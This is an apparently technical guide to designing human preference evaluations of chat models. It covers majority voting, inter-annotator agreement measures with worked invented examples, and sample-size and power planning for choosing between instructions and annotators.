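Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that majority voting is sometimes the best possible rule. In the simplest case, there are two labels and an odd number of equally accurate annotators, who make mistakes independently and are right more than half the time. Majority voting is then optimal if each label's share of the items is larger than the annotators' error rate. For example, if annotators are wrong 20% of the time, each label must apply to more than 20% of items.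 The proof doesn't cover three labels (win, tie and loss), but it suggests that complicated weighting gains little when annotators are similar and neither model wins nearly everything.

Critics of majority voting object to the proof's assumption that each item has a correct label. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) points out that a vote can remove correct answers that only a few people gave. In a chat model study, this happens when only one of three annotators notices a factual error.

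A majority vote can also hide a consistent difference in taste. Suppose two annotators always prefer the new model's detailed answers and the third always prefers the other model's short ones. The new model wins every verdict, although a third of the panel never prefers it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting discards minority views in this way, particularly in judgements of toxicity and safety.

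Weighting annotators by accuracy doesn't preserve a minority's view, because it treats consistent disagreement as error. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Five annotators labelled each of 500 items, and up to a quarter of the labels were random. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods still recovered the majority's view but increasingly missed the minority's.

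Ivey and colleagues' own method, which estimates a separate label for each group, recovered most of both groups' views. The researcher needs to know which group each annotator belongs to and to have enough annotators from each. With five annotators drawn at random, about a third of items would have nobody from the minority group, so a study with three annotators is unlikely to be able to use the method.

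Other evidence against majority labels comes from training classifiers. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trained models to predict each annotator's labels separately, and these models matched or beat those trained on majority labels on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also got better results by grouping annotators who tended to agree. These studies show that individual labels contain useful information, but not that voting picks the wrong winner between two chat models.

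Keeping every judgement is also not enough if nobody uses the disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined reward models, which learn to score answers as people would. Even after training on all the annotators' labels, the models predicted similarly large differences in quality whether or not people agreed on the better answer.

Researchers can often tell a careless annotator from one with different preferences by calculating each person's net win rate. Suppose three annotators judge 108 instructions and have net win rates of +45, +40 and −25 points. Random clicking would give a rate within about 15 points of zero 95% of the time, so it probably doesn't explain the −25. The third annotator may have misread the buttons, which the researchers can check by reading that person's written reasons. If the annotator understood the task, the result to publish is that two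 people preferred the new model and one preferred the other.

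## Measuring how far annotators agree

*Agreement* is how often annotators give the same judgement on the same pair of answers. Researchers have to calculate it from the individual judgements because majority verdicts do not show it. Three people who choose win, tie or loss at random still produce a majority on 78% of instructions.

### Counting matches

In this invented example, two annotators judge the same 100 pairs:

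| | B: win | B: tie | B: loss | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: win | 38 | 8 | 6 | 52 |
| A: tie | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| A: loss | 5 | 4 | 19 | 28 |
| Total for B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of response pairs on which both annotators gave the same judgement, here 38 + 8 + 19 = 65%. With three annotators, researchers usually calculate it for each pairing of annotators and take the average.

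Raw agreement counts every mismatch equally, although win, tie and loss have an order. In 24 of the 35 mismatches, one annotator judged a tie and the other preferred one answer. In the other 11, they preferred different answers, which is a more serious disagreement.

For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues used *tie-discounted accuracy*. A pair scores one point if the two annotators agree, half a point if exactly one of them chose a tie, and nothing if they preferred opposite answers. The invented annotators score 65 + 24/2 = 77%. Two people choosing among the three options at random would score 56% on this measure, compared with 33% for raw agreement, so tie-discounted and raw figures aren't directly comparable.

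The kind of disagreement between annotators can matter a great deal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research ideas, human annotators gave the same judgement only 44.0% of the time. But they contradicted each other just 10.0% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether either idea was better than the other.

### Correcting for chance

Annotators who ignored the answers would still agree sometimes. Several measures correct for this with the same formula:

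(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement:

| Measure | Chance agreement | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Multiply the two annotators' shares for each option, then add up | Two annotators who judged the same pairs | 0.43 |
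| Fleiss' kappa | Square each option's share of all judgements, then add up | Any fixed number of judgements per pair, even from different people | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Multiply each option's share by one minus that share, add up, and divide by the number of options minus one | Two or more annotators, especially when one option dominates | 0.49 |

For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement in the example is 0.52 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.384. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.384) ÷ (1 − 0.384) = 0.43.

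Fleiss' kappa suits the typical study with three annotators. A unanimous vote counts as full agreement, a two-to-one vote as one third because one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, and a three-way split as zero. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* had 70 unanimous votes, 25 two-to-one votes and five three-way splits, so observed agreement was (70 + 25/3)/100 = 78.3%. The reported kappa of 0.71 implies chance agreement of about 25%, as one would expect if annotators used the four labels about equally.

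*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

It works with any number of annotators, allows for missing ratings and lets some disagreements count more than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used it because annotators rated items on a five-point scale and not everyone rated every item.

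With all mismatches weighted equally, alpha in the invented example is 0.43. If a win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, squaring the distances gives a mismatch between a tie and a win or loss a weight of 1, and a mismatch between a win and a loss a weight of 4. The 24 mismatches of the first kind and 11 of the second then give an observed disagreement of (24 × 1 + 11 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0.68. Shuffling the judgements among the pairs would give an average disagreement of 1.51, so alpha is 1 − 0.68/1.51 = 0.55.

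Weighted kappa and Gwet's AC2 extend Cohen's kappa and AC1 by treating some disagreements as more serious than others. A weighted measure usually suits win, tie and loss judgements better, but it assumes that a tie lies between a win and a loss. That assumption is doubtful if annotators use ties to mean "I can't tell".

Researchers can also leave out ties to see how often annotators agree when both pick a winner. *WARP* (2026) calculates kappa this way for model judges, to separate opposite preferences from differences in when judges call a tie. In the invented example, both annotators picked a winner on 68 pairs and agreed on 57, giving a kappa of 0.65. This figure should accompany the one that includes ties, because it leaves out the pairs that were hardest to decide.

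### When nearly every judgement is a win

Kappa can be very low even when annotators agree on most pairs. In another invented study of 100 pairs, each annotator marks 90 as wins for the new model:

| | B: win | B: not a win |
|---|---|---|
| A: win | 82 | 8 |
| A: not a win | 8 | 2 |

Suppose two annotators each give the same label to 90 of 100 pairs and a second label to the other 10, and they agree on 84 pairs. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.11. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which gives (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ 0.82 = 0.80.

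*ChemExplain* (2026) cites the *prevalence problem* as its reason for using AC2 instead of kappa or alpha, arguing that kappa and alpha subtract too much for chance agreement when most ratings fall in one category.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, provide extreme examples. Their benchmark tests whether an assistant knows when to apply a preference that a user stated earlier. Two annotators checked 400 of its situations:

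| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |

Both annotators answered yes to the validity question every time, so chance agreement was also 100% and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. On whether requests were natural and answerable, one annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common. Kappa was high for the last question because the benchmark has equal numbers of situations where the preference should and should not apply.

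A low kappa is still useful in such cases. Between them, the two annotators in the invented study marked 18 pairs as "not a win", but they agreed on only two of these. Their judgements support the claim that people usually prefer the new model, but are weak evidence about which instructions it fails on.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. If two annotators never read the answers and each chose "win" at random 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs on average. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.78, almost as high as in the invented study. A high AC1 in a one-sided study therefore doesn't show that the annotators were paying attention.

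Another alternative, *PABAK*, only rescales raw agreement, doubling it and subtracting one. It is 0.68 in the invented study. *Privacy Washing* (2026) reports PABAK for a panel of three model judges, but notes that it is defined for two raters and describes raw agreement as easier to interpret.

### How much agreement studies find

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Tie-discounted accuracy on 50 shared examples | 82% between crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and authors, 78% between authors |
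| Lyu and colleagues | One annotator against the most common judgement of three others | 67.0% overall |
| *Llama 2* | Gwet's AC2 on a seven-point scale, three raters | 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Raw agreement | 44.0% |

The *LIMA* figures look highest partly because ties earn half credit. A score of 82% could come from raw agreement of 64% to 82%. With 50 examples, each score has a margin of error of up to about 11 points, so the data do not show that authors agreed less than crowd workers.

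For *HREF*, Lyu and colleagues selected 16 annotators from 50 candidates, requiring them to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. An annotator's judgement matched the most common judgement of the other three annotators on the same pair only 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice between the two answers. Two individual annotators would probably agree less often, because one person's judgement is less reliable than the combined judgement of three. If all annotators were equally accurate and ties are ignored, they would agree about 62% of the time.

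Agreement in *HREF* ranged from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning about numerical data. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people apply different standards to open-ended answers. This is a plausible explanation for the 62.6% agreement on brainstorming, but less so for open questions, since the paper's example of one is "Do tomatoes contain MSG?" Some annotators may not have known the answer.

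The models being compared also affect agreement. In *Llama 2*, AC2 was near the bottom of its range when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one clearly won. Evenly matched models may produce answers that are hard to tell apart. The measure may also contribute, because AC2 tends to be higher when most judgements fall on one side. A low score alone therefore does not show that the raters were careless.

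### How often people agree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers written with and without access to personal information about them. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. The other 32% counted as changes, which included preferences that became ties as well as reversals.

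Choices that people first marked "much better" held in 34 of 46 repeats (73.9%), and those marked "slightly better" held in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their model. That was a reasonable precaution, but with so few repeats, the 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Self-agreement limits how much different people can be expected to agree. Suppose there are no ties, and one annotator picks the new model's answer to an instruction with probability p and another with probability q. If repeated judgements are independent, their expected agreement with themselves is p² + (1 − p)² and q² + (1 − q)² respectively, and their expected agreement with each other is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average self-agreement is higher by (p − q)², so it is never below their agreement with each other. If a group of people agree with themselves 68% of the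 time on a set of pairs, they can't be expected to agree with each other more often than that.

The 68% limit comes from participants judging answers to their own past queries, and other tasks may be easier or harder to judge consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people rated how similar two answers were. When they repeated a rating, they gave the same one in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question, and were never off by more than one point. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified annotators often contradicted themselves on complex, high-quality answers, for example by preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A.

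### How errors shrink a lead

Suppose each instruction has a better answer and each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time, with no ties. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Suppose the new model's answer is truly better on 60% of instructions and annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time. They then pick the new model's answer 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time, so its margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6. The number of judgements needed to detect a lead is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so the study needs about (10/6)² = 2.8 times as many.

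| Annotators' accuracy | Agreement between two | A true 60/40 split appears as | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60/40 | 1 × |
| 90% | 82% | 58/42 | 1.6 × |
| 80% | 68% | 56/44 | 2.8 × |
| 75% | 62.5% | 55/45 | 4 × |
| 70% | 58% | 54/46 | 6.3 × |

Under these assumptions, the last column equals 1 ÷ (2 × agreement − 1), so a researcher can estimate it from a pilot. The same square rule applies to the margin. When Lee counted ties as half votes, the margin fell from 13.3 to 10.5 points, and the number of judgements needed for 90% power rose from 186 to 300.

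Random errors of this kind shrink a lead but do not reverse it. If a study with low agreement still finds a clear lead, the true lead may be larger. If it finds no difference, it may have missed one, so low agreement is a particular problem for claims that two models are equally good. None of this applies if the errors favour one model, as when annotators choose the longer answer whenever they are unsure.

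### Error or a real difference of taste

The calculation treats every disagreement as an error, but people can prefer different condolence letters without anyone being mistaken. If 80% of people preferred the warmer of two letters and 20% preferred the plainer one, two people would still agree 68% of the time. The overall result could still be 56/44, but 56% would then be the true share of preferences and would need no correction.

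Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, give some support to this reading. They had model judges compare answers to the same coding problems from the viewpoints of different users. In one match-up, a model's win rate was 3% from a beginner's viewpoint and 91% from an advanced programmer's. Real beginners and advanced programmers may differ less than a model's imitations of them do.

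If disagreement comes from errors, the study needs more careful or better-qualified annotators, but if it comes from differences in taste, the study needs more annotators who resemble the intended users. The level of agreement alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, and a study with one judgement per pair can't measure agreement at all.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three model judges with single votes from users. All three judges disagreed with the user's vote in 15.8% of comparisons, although the expected rate was only 3.5% if each judge had disagreed with users independently. The judges might share a bias, or the users might have cast unusual votes. The paper notes that its data cannot separate these explanations.

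Three kinds of additional data can help:

| Data | Suggests error | Suggests taste |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat judgements | People disagree with themselves about as often as with each other | People are consistent but disagree with each other |
| Stated reasons | "I missed that the code doesn't run" | "I prefer a short letter" |
| Groups of annotators | Who agrees with whom changes from one set of instructions to the next | The same people keep agreeing, for example on preferring detail |

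Repeat judgements are the easiest to analyse. Suppose different people agree 68% of the time in each of two invented studies. In the first study, people agree with their own earlier judgements 70% of the time, so almost all the disagreement is inconsistency within each person. In the second, self-agreement is 92%, and the gap of 24 points shows stable differences between people. By the formula above, two annotators' chances of choosing the new model's answer to a given instruction in the second study typically differ by about √0.24, or 49 percentage points.

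A small study could have three annotators each judge 30 pairs again a few days later, with the two answers swapped. If they agreed with their earlier judgements on 70% of the 90 repeats, the margin of error would be about ±9 points. That is precise enough to tell the two invented studies apart, but not to detect a small difference of taste.

An annotator may give the same judgement twice because of a repeated mistake, not personal taste. Someone who can't spot a false medical claim will probably miss it both times. Written reasons can reveal such mistakes, although people can't always explain their choices reliably. For factual questions, the researcher may need an expert to check the answers on which annotators disagree.

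### Why a threshold does not certify a study

Papers often treat a kappa above about 0.6 as a sign that their human data are reliable. By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. But the same annotators can score above or below 0.6 depending on the measure, the number of options and how one-sided the comparison is. In the example at the start of this section, kappa was 0.43 with ties and 0.65 without them.

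An overall result can be precise even when agreement is low. Suppose that on every instruction, each person has a 60% chance of preferring the new model. Two people then agree 52% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet 400 judgements on separate instructions would be enough to estimate the 60% to within about 5 points. Kappa is 0 here only because the preference is equally strong on every instruction.

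A majority vote can be more accurate than guessing even when annotators barely agree. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked a panel of 48 experts (journal editors and editorial board members) and a panel of 174 junior researchers to sort research ideas into four tiers of quality. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.03 to 0.05 across the two panels. Excluding ties, the experts' majority vote matched the tier of the journal that had published the work 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

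High agreement can come from a bias that the annotators share. If all three always choose the longer answer, kappa is 1 as long as each model sometimes writes the longer one. The study would then be a reliable measure of length but hardly of quality. Strict guidelines can have the same effect, as in the study of television violence.

It also matters which comparisons annotators disagree on. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that each picked the same winner as a human in exactly 60% of comparisons. Some ranked the models substantially better than others, depending on whether their errors fell on closely matched pairs or on pairs with a large gap in strength. A mistake between two nearly equal answers does less harm than one between a good answer and a bad one.

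A small study should report raw agreement, the share of win-loss clashes and one chance-corrected measure, which it should name exactly. "Agreement was 0.7" could mean 70% raw agreement or a kappa of 0.7, which are very different results. If the study also publishes how many instructions received each combination of votes, readers can calculate Fleiss' kappa, alpha and AC1 themselves.

Agreement figures also need a margin of error. Raw agreement of 65% on 50 shared pairs, for example, is uncertain by about 13 points. To estimate the margin for kappa, researchers can repeatedly draw instructions at random from their data and recalculate kappa each time. Lu and colleagues did this 5,000 times, keeping the two related situations in each test item together. A study with three annotators should likewise keep all three judgements of an instruction together, because they are not independent.

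## How many instructions and how many annotators

Most human evaluations of generated text have been too small to detect small differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most designs had too few items, too few raters or both. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 generated texts per evaluation and comes to a similar conclusion. The power calculation behind these warnings still applies to newer models, and a researcher can do it in a few minutes before recruiting anyone.

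### The planning formula

Power depends on how large the true difference is, how many verdicts the study collects and how strong the evidence has to be. The usual standard is 5% significance, which means that if the two models were equally good, the study would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. A common target for power is 90%, which means the study would miss a real difference of the planned size one time in ten.

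Suppose the study has n decisive verdicts and the models are fairly close. The number needed follows in three steps:

1. The share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n.
2. To reach 5% significance, the observed share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.
3. Chance moves the observed share up or down. It passes that threshold 90% of the time only if the true share lies a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it.

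The preference margin δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, or 3.24 × 0.5/√n. Solving for n gives:

decisive verdicts needed ≈ 2.63 ÷ δ²

Lee gives the same formula. For 80% power, the constant is 1.96 instead of 2.63, which reduces the required sample size by about a quarter but doubles the risk of missing the difference.

Ties don't count towards n, the number of decisive verdicts needed, so the researcher divides n by one minus the expected tie rate to get the number of instructions. A true 60/40 split has a margin of 0.1 and needs 263 decisive verdicts. That means 329 instructions if 20% of verdicts are ties, and 438 if 40% are.

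The next table works backwards from common study sizes, with a tie rate of 20%:

| Instructions | Decisive verdicts | Smallest true split detected 90% of the time | The same split as a net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 75.6/24.4 | 41 points |
| 100 | 80 | 68.1/31.9 | 29 points |
| 200 | 160 | 62.8/37.2 | 20 points |
| 300 | 240 | 60.5/39.5 | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 800 | 55.7/44.3 | 9 points |
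| 1,300 | 1,040 | 55/45 | 8 points |

A study of 100 instructions can reliably detect only a lead of more than two to one. Li and colleagues had 85 decisive verdicts, enough to reliably detect a true split of about 68/32, which is close to the 67/33 they observed. Shen and colleagues had 74 decisive verdicts and observed 58/42. If that were the true split, a study of the same size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

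Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. Suppose the true split is 55/45 in the new model's favor and the study has 80 decisive verdicts. The new model needs at least 50 wins for a significant lead, which it gets about 11% of the time. When it does, the study reports a win share of at least 62.5%, a margin at least two and a half times the true one. If only significant results get published, readers will see mostly exaggerated leads.

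The formula uses the number of verdicts, not the number of judgements. Entering all 324 judgements from a study like Li and colleagues' would make the study look much more powerful than it is.

### How large real margins are

Lee calculated margins for 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive judgements:

| Pairs | Preference margin | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
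| Median of all 34 pairs | 32.1 points | 26 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points | 73 |
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 395 |
| Median of the six pairs with margins of 10 points or less | 7.2 points | 506 |

In these figures, the median pair needs only 26 judgements, which doesn't support the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgements than researchers typically collect. Lee attributes the large median margin to selection, because comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. The difficult cases are the six close pairs (17.6% of the total).

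Six pairs are weak evidence for any general figure. Resampling the 34 pairs gives a 95% interval of 5.7 to 18.6 points for the 10th percentile, which corresponds to a range of about 810 to 76 judgements. Lee also reports 13.3 points for the same percentile in a separate analysis of ties, but does not explain the difference. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and the median margin of those three, 3.7 points, would require about 1,900 judgements.

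Close pairs were more common in BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them. There, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 10 points or less. This share is rough, because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive judgements, and a margin based on ten judgements can be off by about 30 points.

A paper that introduces a training method often compares two versions of the same model. Their answers may well be more alike than those of two models from different companies, so planning for a margin near the bottom of Lee's table is safer than planning for the median.

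### What a pilot can and cannot tell

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. The researcher enters the pilot's margin into the formula and checks whether the budget covers the number of judgements required. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 judgements, a margin of 6 points above 50%, so the full study needs about 731. If the pilot shows a margin of 5 points or less, Lee expects the full study to need around 1,000 judgements, and suggests either switching to a curated set of instructions or reporting the comparison as underpowered. Switching can change the question the study answers, since a win on curated instructions may not carry over to ordinary requests.

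A pilot is itself a very small study. If a model wins 28 of 50 judgements, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full study would need only 66 judgements. At 50%, there would be no preference to detect, so no number would be enough. The figure of 731 is therefore very uncertain, because the pilot hardly narrows down how many judgements the full study needs.

Such a pilot can mislead in both directions. If two models are equally preferred, 30 judgements will show a margin of about 7 points on average by chance, and entering that margin in the formula gives a sample size of roughly 500 judgements. If the true split is 60/40, about one in five pilots of 50 judgements will show a margin of 5 points or less. A researcher following Lee's rule might then give up on a comparison that 263 judgements could probably settle.

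Lee found that margins from the first 50 judgements were strongly correlated with the final ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). But many of the early margins could still be off by 10 points. Arena pairs range from near-ties to very one-sided contests, so margins with errors that large can still put the pairs in nearly the right order.

A better starting point is the smallest difference that would matter. If a team would switch models only for a split of 60/40 or wider, it should plan for 263 decisive verdicts whatever the pilot shows. Lee also suggests reporting the smallest margin a study could have detected next to its win rate, so that when there is no clear winner, readers can judge how large a difference the study may have missed.

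A pilot is more useful for estimating the tie rate. Ten ties in 50 judgements give a 95% interval of about 9% to 31%. For a 60/40 split, the study would then need between 290 and 380 instructions, a range that a researcher can budget for. The pilot also shows how long a judgement takes and which guidelines confuse people. If the researcher went ahead only because the pilot looked promising, the main result should exclude the pilot's judgements, since counting them would inflate the lead.

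### One judgement each, or three on fewer instructions

A researcher who can collect 300 judgements from three people could have all three judge the same 100 instructions, or divide 300 instructions among them. To compare these designs, we average the individual judgements, scored +1, 0 or −1 as before, to get the net win rate.

A score varies for two reasons. Instructions differ, because the new model's answer is better on some than on others. Call this the between-instruction variance. Annotators also differ on the same instruction, which gives the within-instruction variance. Averaging several people's scores reduces only the variation within an instruction, while adding instructions reduces both kinds:

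variance = (between-instruction variance + within-instruction variance ÷ annotators per instruction) ÷ instructions

Take invented values of 0.228 between instructions and 0.532 within them. They add up to 0.76, the variance of a single judgement when 50% are wins, 20% ties and 30% losses. For 300 judgements, the formula gives:

| Instructions | Judgements on each | Standard error of the net win rate |
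|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.050 (5.0 points) |
| 150 | 2 | 0.057 (5.7 points) |
| 100 | 3 | 0.064 (6.4 points) |
| 60 | 5 | 0.075 (7.5 points) |

One judgement on each of 300 instructions is the most precise design, and this doesn't depend on the invented values. With B judgements in total and K per instruction, the variance is (K × between-instruction variance + within-instruction variance) ÷ B, which rises with K whenever instructions differ at all.

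The values do affect how much precision is lost. In the example, 30% of the variance lies between instructions. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found that differences between answers accounted for 24% of the variance in ratings when about nine people rated each of two written answers in 100 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 100. That suggests 30% is realistic, though the comparison is rough because the study used ratings of single answers, not wins and losses.

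With the invented values, the 324 judgements in a study like Li and colleagues' provide about as much information as 203 judgements on separate instructions, because judgements on the same instruction partly repeat each other.

More annotators per instruction can be worthwhile if instructions are expensive to prepare. If preparing an instruction costs c times as much as judging it once, the best number of judgements per instruction is √(c × within-instruction variance ÷ between-instruction variance). With the invented values, three is best when c is about 4. Drawing a question from a public test set and running two models on it costs almost nothing, so one judgement is best. If a professional has to write each task, as in *GDPval*, three or more may be sensible.

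### The same choice with majority voting

The calculation so far averages the judgements. A majority vote makes each verdict more reliable, which could favour using three people. In a comparison without ties, suppose the new model's answer is truly better on 60% of instructions and each annotator, as before, picks the better answer 80% of the time. The annotators' errors shrink the new model's measured margin, and voting restores part of it.

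As before, a majority of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time. The new model then wins 0.6 × 0.896 + 0.4 × 0.104 = 57.9% of verdicts, compared with 56% when one person decides. The planning formula gives:

| Judges per instruction | Correct verdicts | New model's wins | Instructions needed | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 56.0% | 731 | 731 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 57.9% | 419 | 1,258 |
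| 2, with a third if they disagree | 89.6% | 57.9% | 419 | about 970 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 58.8% | 336 | 1,682 |

Using three judges per instruction instead of one reduces the number of instructions needed by 43% but increases the number of judgements by 72%. At three minutes per judgement, the reading takes about 63 hours instead of 37. Using a third judge only when the first two disagree saves more than half of the extra time, but a single judge per instruction still takes less time.

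### What studies of rating budgets found

The best direct evidence comes from machine translation. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three raters marked every document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured how often a repeat study ranked the systems consistently with all the significant differences in the original.

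Riley and colleagues found that studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents, so they recommend a single rater per item. They also found large gains when the same person rated every system's output for a given document, which pairwise comparison ensures. They warn that their raters were experts who knew the task well, so the advice may not hold for untrained annotators.

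*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports results in the same direction. When the goal was to best cover a whole panel of annotators, spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings tested, and significantly better in 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. The paper presents these as findings about particular datasets, not as a general rule.

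Some other research seems to contradict this. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) concluded that adding ratings per item is often more effective than adding items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), by Korn and Welty, two of the same researchers, advises that three to five raters are often too few and that more than ten may be needed. A researcher who read only that advice might assign ten people to every pair of answers.

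The disagreement mostly disappears once we look at what Pandita and colleagues measured. Their simulation gives each item its own probabilities, fitted to real data, for the labels that people might choose, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Model A draws its labels from the same probabilities as the people. Model B draws from a version mixed with random noise, so A is better by construction. The simulation then tests whether a study can show this with 100 to 50,000 labels in total and 1 to 500 labels per item.

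The table shows the smallest budget that separated the models at 5% significance with 30% noise, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget. *Plurality accuracy* is how often a model's most common label matches people's most common label. *Total variation* compares the full distribution of labels.

| What people labelled | Plurality accuracy: budget (labels per item) | Total variation: budget (labels per item) |
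|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two labels per item were best for plurality accuracy on four of the five datasets. Measures of the whole distribution needed far more than ten labels per item, since a range of opinion can't be estimated from one person. A count of wins, ties and losses is closer to plurality accuracy because it records one result per instruction.

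Even so, the simulation tests models against human labels. A preference study compares models with each other and has no answer key, because the human judgements are the result. The table therefore supports using more instructions only by analogy.

The same group had earlier studied numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). They found that 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each when the measure was a model's average distance from the human ratings. When they counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. They explain that a small change in an item's score often doesn't change which model wins it. The same reasoning should apply to preference verdicts. However, in *Forest vs Tree*, a similar count did best with 20 to 80 labels per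 item on three of the five datasets, so the two papers don't fully agree.

Both simulations also assume that people's labels on one item are unrelated to their labels on the next, as if new people labelled every item. In practice, a strict rater is strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real labels and keeping track of who gave them. On the toxicity data, where the same raters labelled batches of 20 comments, the total number of labels needed for plurality accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

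The chatbot safety data show the effect more clearly, because all 123 raters labelled all 350 conversations. When model B's labels contained 20% noise, 25,000 labels were enough to separate the models in a simulation that ignored raters' habits, but even 50,000 were not enough in one that accounted for those habits.

This newer work also makes the advice on labels per item less certain. For plurality accuracy, one label per item was still best on the toxicity data, but 40 were best for chatbot safety and 100 for offensiveness. These results don't affect the variance formula for average preference scores, but one label may not be enough for researchers who want to predict a panel's majority label.

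### Reasons to use several annotators anyway

A study with one judgement per instruction cannot measure agreement between annotators, and it has no second judgement that might expose a careless one. A researcher can address both problems without collecting three judgements on every instruction. With 300 judgements, for example, a researcher could give 50 instructions to two people each and another 200 to one person each. This would provide an estimate of agreement and, in the invented example, raise the standard error only from 5.0 points to 5.3.

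Instructions may also be scarce. If a specialised test set has only 80, collecting more judgements per instruction is the only way to increase precision. With the invented values, the standard error is 9.7 points with one judgement per instruction and 7.1 with three. It cannot fall below 5.3, however many people judge each one, because the 80 instructions are a sample.

Some studies need a dependable verdict on each instruction, for example to choose training data or examine the cases where a model lost, and one judgement is not enough for that. Broukhim and colleagues found that the average of three or four people's ratings of an answer was moderately reliable, and that even the average of nine fell just short of "good" by a common convention. Three people are therefore a weak basis for claims about individual instructions, even if the overall count of wins, ties and losses is sound.

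### Three people are a sample of three

The variance formula, like the earlier simulations, assumes that annotators' habits average out. With only three annotators, those habits can't average out much. One of the three may like detailed answers more than most users do, and this preference affects every judgement that person makes.

Suppose each annotator's own net win rate, over a very large number of instructions, typically differs from the average person's by 10 points. With J annotators, this adds 0.1² ÷ J to the variance, and extra instructions do nothing to reduce it. Keeping the other invented values and one judgement per instruction, the standard errors are:

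| Annotators | 300 instructions | 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 5.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 30 | 5.3 points | 3.3 points |

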